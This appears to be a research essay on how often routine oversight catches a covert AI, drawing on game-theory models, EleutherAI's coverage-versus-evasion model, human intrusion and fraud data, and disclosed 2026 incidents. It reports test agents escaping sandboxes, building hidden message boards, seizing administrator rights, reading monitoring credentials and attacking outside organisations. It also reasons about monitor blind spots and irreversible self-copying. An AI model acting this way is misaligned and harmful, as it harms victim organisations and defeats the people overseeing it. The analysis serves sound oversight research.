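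### When a takeover cannot be reversed

All these games measure success by the share of time each side has control. Van Dijk and colleagues say that FlipIt fits an attacker who wants lasting control, not one with a "one-time mission". By that description, it does not fit an AI that needs control only once, to send a copy of itself somewhere nobody can reach.

In the original example, the company controls its server 87.5% of the time, but the attacker is certain to take it over within 28 days. If the irreversible step takes a few minutes, the company's high average control gives it almost no protection. If the step takes 5 uninterrupted days and each takeover comes at a random point in the week, each takeover has a 29% chance of leaving enough time before the next reset. Over thirteen takeovers in a year, the attacker has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

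Regular resets less than 5 days apart would stop this attacker completely. If resets came at random, averaging one a day, each takeover would still have a 0.7% chance of lasting 5 days, which comes to about 8% over the year. Random timing protects against an attacker who learns the schedule, but it occasionally leaves a long gap between resets.

Detection has to win a similar race. Suppose that every day the operation has a chance g of passing the point of no return, and standing oversight has a chance h of noticing it before then. If both chances stay constant, then

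Chance that detection comes first ≈ h / (h + g)

This is the ratio form with m = 1 and daily chances in place of efforts. If h is 0.5%, detection comes first 83% of the time when g is 0.1%, 50% when g is 0.5%, and 20% when g is 2%. Continuous checks therefore work much better against an operation that needs years than against one that needs weeks. A 30% chance of a blind spot would multiply each of these figures by 0.7, and people would still have to mobilise a response in time.

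### Inspection games

So far the frequency of checks has mostly been a matter of habit, but in an inspection game the inspector chooses it. The inspector pays for each check, and the other player gains by breaking a rule unseen. If the inspector always checks, the other player obeys and the checks waste money. But if the inspector then stops checking, the other player again gains by breaking the rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains that in the simplest version, the only equilibrium has both players acting at random, so some violations always occur.

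*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an AI that solves problems and an AI auditor that decides whether to check its answers. Suppose the auditor gains 10 from catching a bad answer, loses 1 for each audit and loses a further 2 for a false alarm. In equilibrium the solver behaves well (10 - 1) / (10 + 2), or 75%, of the time. This share does not depend on the solver's penalty. Doubling the gap between the solver's reward for good behaviour and its penalty for bad behaviour halves the number of audits but still leaves a quarter of the answers bad.

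This equilibrium is not stable in training, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards. In programming tests with a small language model, these adjustments reduced false answers by up to 52%. Their auditor has little reason to check a solver that almost always behaves. A company has the same weak incentive if it bases each year's audits on what the last ones found, but not if a regulator or an insurer requires the audits.

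*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) studies an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to use over a longer period and can detect a violation only while it is happening. In this model, the inspector does not need to know whether a violation has already been missed, because the best plan is the same either way. For example, suppose the inspector has one inspection for twelve months, and the violator would lose as much if caught as it would gain by succeeding. The inspector should use the inspection in the first month with a probability of 1 in 13, in the second (if it is still unused) with a probability of 1 in 12, and so on.

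If the inspector can commit to such a plan in advance, the other player obeys for as long as any inspections remain. But it can count the inspections, and it is free to violate once they run out. Standing oversight avoids this problem because it doesn't run out. However, the inspector in this model always recognises a violation during an inspection and knows roughly what the violator stands to gain and lose. An auditor who has never considered that the server agent might be hostile doesn't know what to look for or what the agent wants.

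### When checks wear out

The detection rate may also fall over time. In August 2026 EleutherAI published the full version of its model of whether people will keep control as AI systems take over the work of building new AI. The model divides that work into a cooperative share and an uncooperative share, which tends to make later systems harder to oversee and correct. Overseers can observe only part of the uncooperative share:

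Observed share = C / (C + E)

C is coverage, the stock of monitors, audits and fixes for known kinds of misbehaviour, and E is evasion, the stock of everything that hides misbehaviour. The formula matches the ratio form with m = 1, but C and E build up over years, so a defender who did nothing today would still have the coverage left from earlier work.

Evasion grows partly because uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection. It also grows whenever AI does more work, even if no system is trying to hide, because larger and faster operations fail in ways that existing monitors don't cover. Suppose C and E are equal, so that overseers observe half of all misbehaviour. If AI work and evasion both double while coverage stays the same, the observed share falls to a third, and after another doubling it falls to a fifth. EleutherAI's central estimate is that AI work doubles every five months,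 so a company that left its monitoring unchanged could go from observing half of AI misbehaviour to a fifth in ten months.

A decline like this limits what repeated checks can achieve. If h starts at 0.5% a day and halves every five months, the chance of detection is 59% in the first year and never passes 67%, even with no blind spots. Baseline defence therefore has to keep growing to stay equally effective.

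In EleutherAI's central case, about half of all misbehaviour is observable at the start, and coverage grows as people and cooperative AI systems add to it. The uncooperative share of AI starts at 5%. It grows because about 6% of the effort to build cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI, and because uncooperative systems pass on their traits as effectively as cooperative ones. Fixes reduce this share, but only for misbehaviour that someone has observed and documented.

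The uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, and settles at about 25%. EleutherAI counts anything above 10% as high risk, though it acknowledges that the exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. About three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, would keep the share just under 10%. Faster fixing soon stops helping, and even an extremely fast rate leaves the share at about 8%, because people have to find problems before they can fix them.

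These results depend on uncertain inputs, so EleutherAI also ran the model with many different values. In 35% of the runs, the outcome was good, meaning the uncooperative share stayed below 10%. The chance of a good outcome was 60% if observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's level when AI's contribution matched people's, and 29% if it was higher. But EleutherAI warns that "a clean record never certifies safety", because for every good run there was a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stayed indefinitely within two percentage points of the good run's.

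Some evidence suggests that later audits can catch what earlier ones missed. When Anthropic retested its older AI systems with newer audits, the measured misbehaviour tended to rise, although the systems had not changed. The model predicts this, because coverage improves while an old system's evasion stays fixed. EleutherAI therefore recommends keeping old systems, records of their work, and old audits, so that researchers can later measure how much the earlier tests missed. Retesting comes too late to stop an operation that is already irreversible, but it could help modellers estimate much more accurately how often today's checks fail.

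EleutherAI acknowledges the model's limits. Several key inputs, including today's observed share and the relative strength of evasion, rest on weak evidence. The model holds many rates constant that probably change, and assumes that fixes are never applied to cooperative work by mistake. It also treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it spread from one generation of AI to the next, which most of it does not. If only a tenth of it spread this way, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

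The model also keeps safety policy fixed, so an alarming discovery never leads people to monitor more or build less. It may therefore be too pessimistic about what detection can achieve. On the other hand, it doesn't include the possibility of losing control permanently. When EleutherAI let the rates fluctuate over time, the proportion of runs that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and kind of fluctuation. A temporary lapse in oversight could be enough to lose control permanently, and a temporary improvement adds little lasting safety to make up for that risk.

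## How often routine defence finds hidden human adversaries

The detection rate of 0.5% a day was only an illustration. Records of hidden human adversaries, such as network intruders, dishonest employees and spies, give some idea of the actual rate. Like the company with the disloyal server agent, most of the victims had routine controls and didn't suspect the person working against them.

### Intruders in computer networks

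Security firms measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before the victim finds out. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, gives a median of 14 days for the attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days in 2024. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from a third party in 34%, and heard from the attacker in the remaining 14%.

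Ransomware attackers lock up a victim's data and demand payment, so they often reveal themselves. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The 14-day median therefore includes many intruders who did not want to stay hidden.

Intruders who did want to stay hidden went undetected for much longer. Mandiant gives a median of 122 days for espionage groups, and the same for North Koreans who get remote IT jobs at foreign companies. These workers are probably the closest human equivalent of the server agent, because the employer gives them their accounts and expects to see them using its systems.

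Intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. The intruders installed it on network appliances that can't run the usual detection software. Many organisations also delete their logs after 90 days, so they couldn't work out how the intruders had got in.

Mandiant sells security services, and its figures come from its own investigations. Companies have little reason to hire investigators if they block an intruder at once, and none if they never notice the intruder, so the sample leaves out the best and worst results of routine defence. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, victims who detected an intrusion themselves did so in about nine days. That could mean that their monitoring was good, or that these intrusions were easier to notice.

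### Fraud at work

Like the server agent, dishonest employees already have permission to be where they are. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, regularly asks investigators about people who cheated their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection.

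Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, far more than internal audits (15%) or management reviews (13%). Just over half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. Employers can encourage tips by offering a hotline or other formal way to report. The median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations that had one and 17 months at those that didn't.

A covert AI might prompt few tips, because nobody outside the company loses anything when the server agent copies itself, whereas a customer who pays a false invoice may complain. If each way of detecting fraud works independently and at a constant rate, removing tips would cut the overall detection rate by 43% and lengthen the median fraud from 12 months to 21.

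People with more authority also seem to be harder to catch. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months, and those by owners and executives 23 months. If the same pattern holds for AI, an agent will become harder to catch as the company gives it more authority.

The table converts some of these medians into the constant detection rate that would produce them.

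| Hidden adversary | Median time undetected | Detection rate per day | Chance of detection within 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All network intruders | 14 days | 4.8% | 99% |
| Espionage groups and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | 0.57% | 43% |
| Fraudulent employees below manager | 8 months | 0.28% | 25% |
| All workplace fraud | 12 months | 0.19% | 17% |
| Fraudulent owners and executives | 23 months | 0.10% | 9% |

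So an h of 0.5% is about right for a patient intruder and too high for a typical fraud. All these rates include detections that came from tips, warnings from outsiders and attackers' own announcements, so the rate for standing oversight alone must be lower.

The fraud data also bear on whether checks miss frauds by chance or keep missing the same ones. If the detection rate were constant and the median fraud lasted 12 months, 25% of frauds would last more than two years and 3% more than five. The ACFE figures are 22% and 5%, close to what chance would produce. This seems to support the optimists, since repeated checks work best when misses are independent. But the sample includes only detected frauds, so it would leave out any in a complete blind spot.

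### What happens to the cases nobody finds

Every figure so far covers only adversaries who were eventually found. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes the same problem in medicine, where a patient whose tumour the doctor missed may never return to the clinic, so researchers don't learn of the error. The ACFE acknowledges that concealment may make the true extent of fraud impossible to measure.

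Median detection times can be very misleading because they leave out intrusions that are never detected. Suppose the published median is 14 days, and each intrusion that will eventually be detected has the same chance of being found on any day it remains hidden. If 30% of all intrusions are never detected, defenders take 25 days to find half of the total. If 45% are never detected, they take 48 days, and if more than half are never detected, they never find half. The published median is the same in all three cases.

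Better detection can make the published figures look worse. If a company starts examining its network appliances and finds an intruder who has been there for two years, that case raises the median dwell time. The median's rise from 11 to 14 days in 2025 could therefore mean that intruders hid better, or that defenders found some they would once have missed. The share of victims who found the first evidence themselves rose from 43% to 52% in the same year, so defenders may well have improved.

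Field data also omit attempts that routine controls prevented. For example, some employees would have stolen if they could have approved their own invoices. Leaving out these cases makes baseline defence look weaker than it is, while leaving out the adversaries nobody found makes it look stronger. Nobody can tell from the detected cases alone which effect is larger.

### Planted targets

Experimenters can directly measure how often people miss targets by hiding the targets themselves. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, according to *Why do we miss rare targets?* (Rich, Kunar and colleagues, 2008). Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence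 effect.

Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the ordinary work of a hospital's breast cancer screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case as out of place. About 1% of the images they read during the study showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12%.

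The radiologists in the laboratory also knew they were in an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues considered this unavoidable, since doctors would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. They doubted that motivation explained the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real.

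These experiments are the planted tests that a modeller would want for estimating baseline defence. If m is 1, finding 70% of the cancers instead of 88% is equivalent to having about a third of the effective effort. For the volunteers, the drop from 93% to 70% is equivalent to having less than a fifth. These discounts are moderate compared with the one for a company that spreads its effort over 50 places, where only a fiftieth counts. But the radiologists looked at every image and knew what cancer looks like, so the discount for low expectations would come on top of any discount for places the company doesn't check and tricks it doesn't know.

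A hostile AI might also be much rarer than cancer was in these experiments. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. A player has less at stake than a security analyst, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to see.

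Real baggage screeners have sometimes done even worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95%, though the rarity of threats may not be the only cause. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), 125 new screeners found threats more reliably when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did.

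#### Why people miss rare things

People seem to miss rare targets mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much less willing to report one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

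This caution is often sensible. In the mammography study, radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of healthy cases when cancer was rare and 27% when it was common, although that difference could be chance. Suppose an auditor of computer logs had the same error rates, and one record in 10,000 was hostile. Switching from the cautious standard to the more suspicious one would add about 3,900 false alarms for each extra hostile record caught. An auditor who assumes that a misdirected backup is a mistake is likewise accepting a greater chance of missing a hostile act in order to avoid many false alarms.

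The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies reported larger shifts, possibly because of publication bias, and they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right, which an auditor rarely learns. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and count more doubtful examples as part of a category as clear ones become scarce.

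If caution is the problem, practice on planted attacks might help. In laboratory experiments, short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback made people better at finding rare targets afterwards, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this practice also led to more false alarms. A company that tried this with its auditors would need enough staff to investigate the extra alerts.

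#### Second looks and unexpected targets

A second reader would have caught many of the cancers that the radiologists missed in routine work. Of those 15 cancers, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. This is encouraging for a company that can check the same records twice.

*Errors in visual search* reports that people miss clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but tend to miss the same faint targets again. If this carries over to computer logs, a second audit would help much less when the agent's transfers look almost exactly like backups. Drawing attention to the faint targets reduced the repeated misses somewhat, but a company can do that only if it knows roughly what the disguise looks like.

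Having low expectations is also different from having none. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules that might be lung cancer. One set of scans also contained an inserted picture of a gorilla, which was large and dark, unlike the nodules. Only four of the radiologists reported it. An auditor who checks backups for wasted storage could similarly overlook a hostile transfer in plain view. A company that has never considered the possibility of a hostile AI may therefore do worse than the figures for rare targets suggest, even if its staff read every log.

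### Removing police patrols

Experiments with planted targets measure how well a check works, but they don't show what would happen without it. A 12-month experiment that began in Kansas City, Missouri, in 1972 came closer to showing this. It varied the amount of routine police patrol across 15 beats, the areas to which a police force assigns its officers. CEBCP's *Neighborhood*, a summary from the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, reports that some beats received no preventive patrol, and officers entered them only when a resident called. Other beats received extra patrols, and the rest kept their usual level.

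Police patrol is the most familiar form of standing oversight. *Kansas City Preventive Patrol Experiment* (Kelling, Pate and colleagues, 1989) found that neither increasing patrol nor removing it from several neighbourhoods for a year had a measurable effect on crime, residents' fear of crime or police response times. This makes it harder to infer the strength of a defence from its budget.

However, police effort in the beats without patrol was low rather than zero. Residents could still call the police, and a burglar still risked arrest. In the two-stage model, the experiment changed how much the police watched for crime themselves, but not whether they responded when a victim raised the alarm. A complete police strike, in which nobody answered calls either, would be a better test of zero effort.

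Tips and calls from victims are much less useful against a covert AI. A household knows when it has been burgled, but the company with the server agent has lost nothing it would miss. If most human offenders are found through such reports, a company can't assume that its patrols will find a covert AI without them.

The patrols might also have made no difference simply because they were spread too thinly, since a patrol car that covers a whole neighbourhood will seldom pass a burglary in progress. We can't infer from the result what the same officers would achieve if they concentrated on the few street corners with the most crime. The experiment covered only 15 beats, so it could have missed a modest effect, and the CEBCP rates it as only moderately rigorous.

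Criminals may not have realised that the patrols had stopped, so the old routine could have kept deterring them. A company could likewise benefit from audits it has quietly abandoned, until an AI with access to its records noticed that they had stopped.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen's case shows how long an insider can go undetected when routine checks hardly apply to them. He worked in counterespionage at the FBI and sold secrets to the Soviet Union and then to Russia. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) dates the start of his spying to November 1979, three years after he joined the FBI. He continued intermittently until his arrest in February 2001, more than 21 years later.

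Luck alone is very unlikely to explain how long he lasted. At the constant detection rate implied by the fraud data, his chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 2.5 million, or about one in 1,600 if he was active for only half of that time. Spying differs from fraud, and he is famous because his case was extreme, but these odds suggest that the FBI's checks kept missing him for the same reasons.

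In his review, the Inspector General blamed the FBI's poor oversight more than Hanssen's skill, according to CBS News' *FBI's Blind Eye Aided Spy*. Hanssen had little supervision, and the FBI had few checks that might have deterred him or tracked the documents he took. He also took risks that better oversight might have exposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Blind Mole Hunters* (2003) reports that he used an FBI telephone line and answering machine to communicate with his Russian handlers. Two years after his arrest, FBI agents still couldn't tell immediately if someone had read their sensitive computer files, according to Deseret News' *FBI faulted for not detecting spy earlier*.

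Sceptics could cite Hanssen as a case where a large defensive effort missed the adversary. The FBI was responsible for catching spies and employed people who were good at it. Optimists can reply that the FBI had neglected its internal security, so the case doesn't show how well-run access controls and audits would have performed.

Mobilising against a recognised threat was also not enough to direct the FBI's search at Hanssen. The FBI investigated how the Soviet Union was learning about its secret sources, but CBS News reports that the bureau was reluctant to consider that one of its own people might be the spy.

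Suppose investigators have 100 units of effort and are sure that a spy exists, but think there is only a 5% chance that the spy is a colleague. If they divide their effort accordingly, they spend 5 units on their own organisation. They then have a 33% chance of finding a spy who commits 10 units there, compared with 91% if they had spent all 100 units there. A company that discovered a leak and looked only for foreign hackers would make the same mistake if its server agent were responsible. A modeller should therefore not assume that every alarm directs the full mobilised response at the AI.

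A later case suggests that this reluctance was hard to overcome. Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI intelligence analyst, sent dozens of classified documents to opposition politicians in the Philippines. The Los Angeles Times (2007) reports that his colleagues had raised concerns, but supervisors didn't act on them promptly. The FBI began to investigate aggressively only after another agency alerted it. Routine vigilance produced a warning in this case, and most of the delay came afterwards.

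Hanssen was two months from mandatory retirement when the FBI arrested him. If he had retired first and never been identified, there would be no case to study, and the FBI's record against spies in its own ranks would look better.

### Where an AI differs from a dishonest person

People give themselves away in ways an AI might not. The ACFE found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. The server agent has no private life for colleagues to notice, and it doesn't need to spend stolen money. Fraud also tends to leave a shortage in the accounts, but copying a file leaves the original in place.

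An AI can also work as many cooperating copies. The fraud data don't show that larger conspiracies are discovered sooner. Frauds by one person, by two people and by three or more all lasted a median of 12 months, while the median loss rose from $55,000 for one person to $324,000 for three or more. Perhaps accomplices helped each other get around the controls, which would offset the greater risk that one of them talked. The groups most prone to talking may also have been caught before they stole much, and the longest-running frauds may still be undiscovered. Even so, a modeller shouldn't assume that a hundred cooperating copies of an agent would be much easier to detect than one.

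Speed is another reason to treat the human figures as too hopeful. A fraud that takes a year gives auditors many chances to catch it, but an AI might finish a harmful operation in hours. Human attackers are already getting faster. According to Mandiant, the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If standing oversight detected an operation at the same rate as it detects patient intruders, it would have about a 0.6% chance of catching one that takes a day.

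In other respects, the human cases are too pessimistic about detecting covert AI. Hanssen could read documents without leaving a record that anyone checked. A company, however, can record every command its agent runs and audit the records again later, as long as it keeps them and the agent can't alter them.

Companies can also test an AI far more often than a person. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert 100 test cases into a hospital's work without disrupting it. A company could give copies of its server agent thousands of chances to steal data in a day, and plant thousands of fake thefts in its logs to test the monitors. The results would be less informative if the agent recognised the tests, as some current models do, but an employer can hardly test its staff this way.

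Automatic monitors may not overlook rare things the way people do. They don't get bored, and a company can set how much evidence triggers an alert instead of leaving it to an auditor's habits. But a monitor trained almost entirely on innocent records might learn to classify everything as innocent. The company could test for this by planting hostile records at different frequencies, as the psychologists did, and checking whether the miss rate rises as they become rarer.

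## What routine oversight caught and missed in the AI incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four AI developers disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. These cases resemble the server agent more closely than fraud or espionage does. The developers gave the agents their access and had monitoring and security staff, yet at least two did not know for weeks or months what the agents had done.

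In such tests, a company has a model attack a practice target to see how dangerous the model would be in a criminal's hands. The model is meant to stay in a sandbox, a sealed environment with no open route to the internet.

### Four signals at OpenAI

The fullest record is OpenAI's technical report, published in August. Its agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal store called Artifactory. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, turning the store into an unintended message board. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet through the store.

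Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not mention any action that followed.

The second signal came on 27 June, the day after agents gained administrator rights over the store. A security monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit software flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

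A week later, the agents overloaded the store, and it failed. The outage began late on 4 July and led to an alert on 5 July. *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, from Axios (2026), likewise says the outage started the internal investigation. This time, responders found an administrator account that the agents had created. They took the store offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the store and blocked the flaws they had found. Testing resumed on 7 July.

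By 8 July, agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. They compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July, when the monitoring tool detected unusual activity by accounts linked to the store. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

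On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, which it had already done. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

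The agents' message board existed for about 14 days before anyone noticed it, which happens to match Mandiant's median for network intruders. But OpenAI did not disable the parts of the store that agents were using for messages until 20 July, 69 days after the first note, so most of the delay came after detection. In the two-stage model, this would mean that staff were fairly likely to notice the agents but unlikely to recognise a threat that called for a full response.

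The setting probably explains much of this. Suppose staff start out thinking there is a 1% chance that something is wrong. On an office network, a scan might be 100 times as likely when something is wrong as when nothing is, so seeing one would raise their estimate to about 50%. In a test that asks agents to hack, a scan might be only twice as likely when the test has got out of control, so seeing one would raise their estimate to about 2%. OpenAI does not give the on-call staff's reasons, and it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals.

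Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. When OpenAI repaired the store in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified it eight days before the outage alert. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

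The repair failed because OpenAI replaced the store but let the same models use it again, a factor that FlipIt leaves out. The models were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuild. One of them had been in training while the first message board existed. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain administrator rights. A company that replaces a suspect model therefore also has to remove whatever that model left behind.

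### What others say about OpenAI's discovery

Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, a July Reuters story, gives a different account of how OpenAI found out. Two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Staff then found clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18–19 July, but Reuters could not establish what made them look. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that staff did not know their models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face's disclosure.

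OpenAI says its own monitoring tool started the investigation, which would mean that standing oversight did eventually lead to a mobilised response. If Hugging Face's announcement prompted the search instead, OpenAI was relying on another company's detection. Both accounts could be partly true, since the alert concerned the attack on OpenAI's own systems and contained nothing about Hugging Face. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

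Reuters also heard that staff had earlier found notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's constraints. One person said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not link either report to the July attack. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that it often runs several tests at once, and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. When staff are already struggling to keep up, more testing could lower the detection rate even if the monitoring stayed the same.

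In September, outsiders found activity that had begun months earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, another Reuters story, reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent strangely formatted files to its servers from 13 May. He and other researchers thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, though they saw no sign that it had succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers said the activity went further than OpenAI's report described.

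Wiedermann-Moeller argued that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July attack. But OpenAI would have had to act on the discovery, and its response to stronger evidence on 27 June makes it doubtful that it would have. OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face of his findings, which suggests that Hugging Face had missed the probing too.

OpenAI's agents had also attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of the attack only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, discovered it.

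### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face had no particular reason to expect an attack by another company's test agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company routinely uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise in its security data. Several of those warnings together exposed the intrusion. The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

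That is much faster than Mandiant's 14-day median, but an intruder that takes thousands of actions a day is presumably easier to notice than a patient one.

Hugging Face could also have detected the attack faster. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises a later report by the company, which found that several layers of security had produced warnings during the attack, but the system rated them too low, so nobody connected them in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe warning pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down.

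The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator access across several clusters of servers. Suppose that Hugging Face takes two days on average to detect such an attack, that the agents take half a day on average to do serious damage, and that the hourly chance of each event stays constant until it happens. Detection would then come first only 20% of the time. If the new alerting cut the average detection time to two hours, detection would come first 86% of the time. A detection rate that would be excellent against human intruders is too low for an attack this fast.

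While responding to the attack, Hugging Face tried to analyse it with commercial AI models, but their safety controls blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company switched to an open-weight model, which it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack.

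Hugging Face's detection of the agents is good evidence for the optimists' argument that defences against people also obstruct machines. The agents were plainly intruders on Hugging Face's servers, whereas at OpenAI they had permission to be on the system and instructions to hack something. The server agent is in a similar position at its own company, but it would look like any other intruder to an outsider whose computers it tried to use.

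Hugging Face's defences also helped OpenAI, which identified its agents partly by comparing credentials with Hugging Face. A modeller who counts only the developer's own oversight will therefore underestimate the baseline defence against an AI that has to attack outsiders. Outside defences add nothing against an AI that can get what it needs inside its own company.

### Monitoring that did not cover the tests

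OpenAI had stronger monitoring than it applied to these tests. It had monitored models' reasoning mainly when employees used coding agents, and less during training and testing. It also ran the tests without the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, because those safeguards would have hidden what the models could do.

After the incident, OpenAI tested its production safeguards on records of what the agents had done. One safeguard has a second model review risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

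The company produced these results itself, already knowing what the agents had done. Some of the production safeguards would also have flagged ExploitGym, because its tasks involve hacking. Staff can't use an alarm that goes off in every hacking test to identify the one where agents have escaped. Staff also have to act on an alarm, and on 27 June they did not do enough.

Outside critics were blunter. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the monitoring inadequate because it did not alert the researchers running the test. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that analysing agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring".

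OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and tests of its most advanced models and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. It has also restricted network access and is adding tripwires and automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls work. If OpenAI published the results of those probes, modellers could use them, like the planted tests, to estimate baseline defence.

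The change most relevant to 27 June is that OpenAI now expects the teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and it pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. Responders on 27 June had confirmed that the agents were using the store to move through the network, so the new rule would probably have stopped the test if the alert had reached those teams.

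The rule will be hard to maintain if most alerts are harmless. Anthropic had trouble with a similar process before its own incidents. Its automatic monitors flag training tasks that reward cheating, but Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

### How the other developers found their incidents

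Anthropic's routine monitoring found none of the break-ins by its models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own past tests for signs that models had reached the internet. The search, which covered 141,006 test runs, began on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by 24 July. A contractor's test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake, and the models had attacked real organisations while looking for their practice targets.

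The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. If routine oversight had a 5% chance of noticing it each day, the chance of missing it for 90 days would have been about 1%, so the actual daily chance was probably much lower. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, its search took about a day, although the evidence had been in its records all along. This is the clearest comparison in the 2026 incidents between standing oversight and a targeted search by the same company, and it strongly favours the sceptics.

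Even the targeted search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic disclosed in a later assessment. The search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and staff found the incident in August while assembling records for METR. The company then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million for one of its Claude models to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The incidents involved seven test runs, or about one for every 69 million records searched, which is too rare for any human auditor to find by reading a sample.

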